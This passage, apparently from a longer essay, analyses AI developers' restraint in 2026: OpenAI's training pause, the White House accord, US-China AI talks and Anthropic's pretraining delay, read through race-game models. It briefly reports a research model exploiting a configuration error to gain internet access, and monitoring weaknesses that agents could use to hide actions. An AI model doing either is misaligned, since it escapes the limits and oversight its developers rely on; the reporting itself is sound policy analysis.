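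On September 20, OpenAI stopped again, pausing training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed training on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI later said that the pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards, as NDTV Profit reported in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

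Outsiders had little chance to verify the pause while it lasted. OpenAI restarted training 22 days before disclosing it on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That delay was twice as long as the pause. A rival holding back only because OpenAI had paused could have kept waiting for three weeks after the restart, unless it had heard privately. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

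### The White House accord and the talks with China

On September 29, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's new name for AI. The one-page document calls for internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that tracks how the company fixes problems. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no enforceable duties, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. The law firm Arnold & Porter says in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that such voluntary promises can gradually change what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that haven't signed.

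On December 3, the companies that signed the AI accord, including Meta and Nvidia, agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These measures don't limit how fast a company may develop AI, which may be why Meta and Nvidia could sign so soon after objecting to a slowdown. The auditors will monitor model safety, but unless they also examine how much computing power goes into new models, rivals won't be able to tell from the audits whether a company has secretly sped up.

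The United States and China resumed official discussions on AI in May after a break since 2024, according to IANS. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September as candid and constructive. The visit produced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, which also includes the vice president and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Claire Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

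Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to help the two sides avoid misunderstandings, share good practices for testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control, and warn each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. At the meeting on November 19, the presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, as Rediff reported in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said the United States would still restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

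These agreements are evidence that rivals can cooperate on AI in a year when the prize seems to be approaching. But they don't require either country to slow down, so neither gives up its chance of winning. An incident channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it won't reveal a secret program, because a country that is cheating has no reason to report it. Amodei wants to combine talks with export controls that keep China behind. In the models, a large American lead makes it easier for the United States to pause but gives China more reason to race.

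### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the year's most direct act of restraint, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a large model, from November to January. Amodei announced the delay on November 30. Its purpose was to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make it work, from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. He considered six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay could use up half the lead.

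The actual loss may be much smaller. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, which makes up for part of it. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Even a selfish developer could accept losing a few days to appear committed to restraint.

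Anthropic is also testing a rule to wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research to make later models more capable. Lifland estimates that following this rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland thinks would delay full automation by about two months. Waiting periods address one of the main weaknesses of retaliation. If each model helps build the next, a company that breaks away early gets further ahead with every generation, and a pause between generations gives rivals more time to respond.

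Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training begins. But Anthropic told investors in an October 26 filing, before its shares went on sale, that it would delay training a new model by more than a month. A false statement in that filing would carry legal risks, so the delay is probably real, even if rivals can't check its length.

Other work continued. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models on November 9. OpenAI and Google also released new models, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* in late November. In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He was more skeptical than he had been in January, even though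 Anthropic was now slowing down without waiting for its competitors.

OpenAI responded within hours. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The two also said they wanted many companies to succeed instead of a race with a "sole winner," and that shared standards would protect careful developers from falling behind, according to Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*. An enforced limit would make the prize smaller, and in almost every model of these races a smaller prize reduces the temptation to race. But OpenAI proposes to measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well an AI model predicts text. Its chief scientist conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News. Rivals might therefore disagree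 about who had reached a limit.

Congress had passed no new law eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay (*AI leaders beg*, Ya Libnan, 2026, reposted from Axios).

### Five explanations of the same events

Unraveling predicts that restraint will decline as the time left in the race shrinks, even if nothing else changes. Anthropic's February policy fits this prediction, as do the separate rejections of a slowdown by Trump and Chinese officials. The one-sided pauses later in the year do not fit, because no player in the unraveling proof shows restraint alone, even briefly.

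A defender of the theory could reply that the companies were already racing in January, so they had little cooperation to lose, and that giving up a few days or weeks is hardly restraint. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to test. If continued racing confirms it and short pauses don't count against it, the only evidence against it would be a long pause that set a company back in the race.

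If **shared fear of disaster** is driving events, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models of races that can end in disaster for everyone, restraint should increase as systems become more dangerous, and developers should slow down more once they see a rival do so. Events from February to November broadly fit the first prediction, but there is less evidence for the second. Altman matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators within hours, but that promise was to disclose more, not to slow development.

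A company responding only to its own incidents would pause soon after something went wrong and resume once it had fixed the problem, whatever its rivals were doing. OpenAI's 11-day pause fits this pattern closely, but Anthropic's six-week delay doesn't if Amodei is right that no incident caused it. However, he also gave the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down and urged every company to act as if the attack had been its own, so the incident may have influenced Anthropic too.

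The least flattering explanation is that the leading companies were protecting themselves from competition. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," because big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than startups. He had earlier accused the leading companies of using safety as an excuse to suspend antitrust law and form a cartel. If this explanation is right, leading companies would favor rules that burden smaller competitors, and challengers and suppliers would object, as Meta and Nvidia did. It doesn't explain why a leading company would delay its own training before any such rules existed, unless the delay was cheap advertising.

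Amodei's proposals contain evidence against this view too. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these passages with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company seeking shelter from regulation would probably ask for neither. But UA.News also reports that in October, critics criticized a leaked draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress, and that one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise the part on whether federal rules would override state law.

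If **pressure from investors and regulators** explains the restraint, it should coincide with share sales and political scrutiny. The timing is suggestive, since Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 and Amodei published his second essay 11 days later. But it is unclear whether investors wanted restraint. AI stocks fell after the September calls for a slowdown, and Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, saw the market as a strong incentive to keep going. But a Semafor editor cited by UA.News argues that slower development could please investors, because each new generation of models costs far more than the last. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the second essay, but index funds also had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

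Staff are another source of pressure. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, competitors become more interested in adopting it. If so, restraining while a rival races is worth more than the models assume. If it earned 2 points in the running example instead of 0, a developer would do better to restrain when its rival raced (2 points rather than 1), but it would still do better to race when its rival restrained (5 points rather than 3). The most likely result would be one careful company and one fast one, which would not help much if the danger comes from whichever company is ahead.

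Evidence from one year can't separate these explanations because their causes grew stronger at the same time. Between July and November, the agents' attack took place, progress accelerated, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at some point, and the White House was planning to vet new models. The leading developers are also few and react to one another, so three companies calling for a slowdown on the same day are not three independent pieces of evidence.

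Outsiders know about product launches and published promises, but they know little about how much computing power a company devotes to its next model, which is where restraint matters most. Like the selfish player in the 1982 model, a developer that planned to race at the end could still behave as these companies did.

Anthropic's next decision could be more informative. Amodei has said that the company will extend its delay if its safety and security work is not good enough by January. Neither unraveling nor an effort to please investors would easily explain an extension made with no new incident, after the company's share sale, and while a rival was catching up. But if training starts on schedule, outsiders will not be able to tell whether Anthropic had finished the work or the competition had become too close.
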